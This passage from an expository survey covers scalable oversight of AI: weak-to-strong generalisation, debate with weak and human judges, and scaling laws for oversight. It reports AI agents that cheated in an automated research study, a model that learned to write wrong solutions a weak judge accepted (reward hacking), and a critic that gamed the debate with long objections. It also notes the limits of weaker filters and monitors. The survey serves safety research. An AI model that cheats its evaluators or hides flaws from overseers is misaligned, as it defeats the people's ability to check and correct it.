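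A diagonal argument cannot produce such a generator. The generator would have to run the predictor to print the opposite of each prediction, but the predictor takes more time than the generator has. Cryptographers instead assume that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Neither exists if every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

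A pseudorandom generator produces the same bits whenever it starts from the same seed, so an AI developer who records a system's random numbers can usually rerun it exactly. Some cryptographic assumptions imply that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot, in general, detect every harmful message that the model could understand or produce.

### Measuring skill

Two AI systems with the same time limit can still differ in skill. Language models of the same size do about the same number of operations for each word they write, but one may solve far more problems than another because of its training. No theorem predicts how such a difference affects oversight, because nobody can describe exactly what a model learns in training. Researchers therefore measure the effect by having a weaker model or a person supervise a stronger model.

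An experiment can show how well particular overseers do on realistic questions, including whether an honest debater finds the flaw that a theorem assumes it can find. But it covers only the systems and strategies that the researchers tried, and they can score the results only on questions whose answers are already known. A theorem about all possible provers applies even to provers that nobody has built and to questions that nobody has answered.

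### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one without copying its errors, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure:

1. Train a small model on questions with the right answers. This model is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher answer new questions, and train a large model, the student, on those answers, including the wrong ones.
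3. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with right answers − teacher's score).

If a weak teacher scores 60%, a stronger student trained on its answers scores 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers scores 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, or 0.6 of the gap. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student trained only on a GPT-2-level teacher's answers recovered a substantial fraction of the gap.

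This is possible because a student does not have to reproduce every label it sees. Suppose a teacher gets 30% of its labels wrong at random. A student that looks for a simple rule behind the labels may find the right one, because random errors follow no rule. If the teacher gets every question of a certain kind wrong, its errors follow a rule, and the student can learn that rule too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected gain to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's. The paper's theory suggests a gain is more likely when the student approximates an average of the teacher's possible predictions, which removes some of the teacher's random variation.

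More supervision is not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a simple statistical model in which the student gains most from an intermediate number of labels. It also cites large experiments with language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

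The student also needs some prior knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that pre-training, the initial training on unlabelled data, is necessary for the effect in a simplified mathematical model. It supports this with experiments on hundreds of partly trained models, but its tests with large language models mostly concern judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The learner in Gold's theorem has no such prior knowledge and starts with only a list of all programs.

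A larger gap between teacher and student can make the teaching less effective. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved more with a 7-billion teacher than with a 1.5-billion one. The paper also reports that larger students gain more, based on a 3-billion teacher improving a 7-billion student more than a 1.5-billion teacher improved a 3-billion one. But the smaller student also had a weaker teacher, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of student size.

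### A search that closed almost the whole gap

The largest reported recovery comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study at Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. It used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies, and the researchers took the right answers from existing datasets. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

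One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.75, used the student's representations of the examples to find reliable labels. It checked whether the teacher had given the same label to examples that the student represented similarly, then trained the student on the half of the examples that scored best on this and a few related measures.

The figure of 0.97 should be read with caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the right answers. No student trained on those answers directly, but the agents could use the scores to choose which methods to keep. The search thus had help that a real overseer lacks, much as the learner in Brand and Dowe's game gets its extra power from the scorer. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each maths problem, which was usually right. The researchers disqualified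 the cheating they found.

Tests on other data gave mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect that they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely, but so far near-complete recovery has been shown only in small models.

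### Weak judges and strong debaters

A weaker model or a person can judge a stronger model's answers instead of supplying answers. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single strong model argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on maths, coding and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judges.

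*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In the experiment, a strong model proposes an answer, a second copy of it acts as a critic and agrees or objects, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks, checked by automatic tests, and 120 visual puzzles, checked against hidden solutions. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every answer.

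| Debater | Judge | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

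The small changes in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. The debater's lead in solving problems is almost the same in the first two rows, but only the first judge benefited from debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. It helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking once there was a critic. They acknowledge that, with only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

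Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a weak judge to train a stronger model to solve competition-style maths problems. The model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and solved about 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

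Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the right answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. Burns and colleagues measured the gap from the weak supervisor's own accuracy, which here is the judge's 66.7%. By that measure, training without a critic closed about 56% of the gap at its peak, and debate raised this to about 76%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, unlike in training without a critic. This matters more than the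 higher peak, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also report that debate failed at first because the critic learned to write long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting objections to at most 150 words prevented this but also prevents critics from explaining complicated errors. The model learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, though adding a round in which the solution's author replied to the critic compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they did not train their debaters.

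### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 could correct false beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The five experiments with people involved 507 non-experts. In the main one, judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, closing about 28% of the gap to a perfect score. In the consultancy version, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not statistically significant.

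The judges' accuracy improved modestly. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, and the judges started below this because the researchers made sure that about half of them began with a false general belief. Groups did somewhat better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising for human judges than for AI ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these AI judges already answered most questions correctly and so had much less room to improve.

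The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with a procedure in which two strong models try to settle their disagreement step by step. The procedure did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest of three judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with the two stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of strong models, and a second pair showed no clear difference between judges.

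### How success changes with the gap

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes errors hard to detect by having 15 language models check one another's solutions. The 4,444 problems covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. Stronger models made fewer errors, but their errors were more convincing, so the checkers missed a larger share of them.

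The checker's skill mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where models that solved more problems were also better at checking. Extra skill made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones checking improved only once skill reached a certain threshold. A stronger overseer therefore does not always help, and Zhou and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o was no more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters, especially when the solutions came from strong models.

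Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If an overseer has rating G in a particular game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for the two roles and compared these with its general rating from a public ranking of chatbots. They expect skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once further ability no longer helps.

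One of their games is Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a secret killer by discussion and voting. More capable models played both roles better, but skill at detection rose faster than skill at deception. In the debate game, a judge had to answer a question with a known correct answer. On the main set of questions, judges with greater general ability did better, while the debaters' general ability made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. One likely reason is that a debater faces an opponent that can point out its errors, whereas the checkers in Zhou and colleagues' study had nobody to do this for them.

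Engels and colleagues also calculate what happens if people close a large gap in stages, using each approved model to oversee a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the final system is 400 points ahead. Closing the gap in a single stage succeeds 9% of the time. If it is split into four stages of 100 points, each stage succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time.

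Stages help if the game favours the overseer. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76% of the time, or about 58% overall. With four, the overall rate drops to 52%. Engels and colleagues use the ratings from their experiments to estimate the best chance of success across a 400-point gap at 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia, with lower figures for larger gaps.

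These estimates extend straight lines fitted to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may not follow those lines. The calculation also assumes that a model that passes one stage can be trusted as the overseer in the next. If one model succeeds in hiding a flaw, every later stage relies on an overseer that may not be trying to find the truth.
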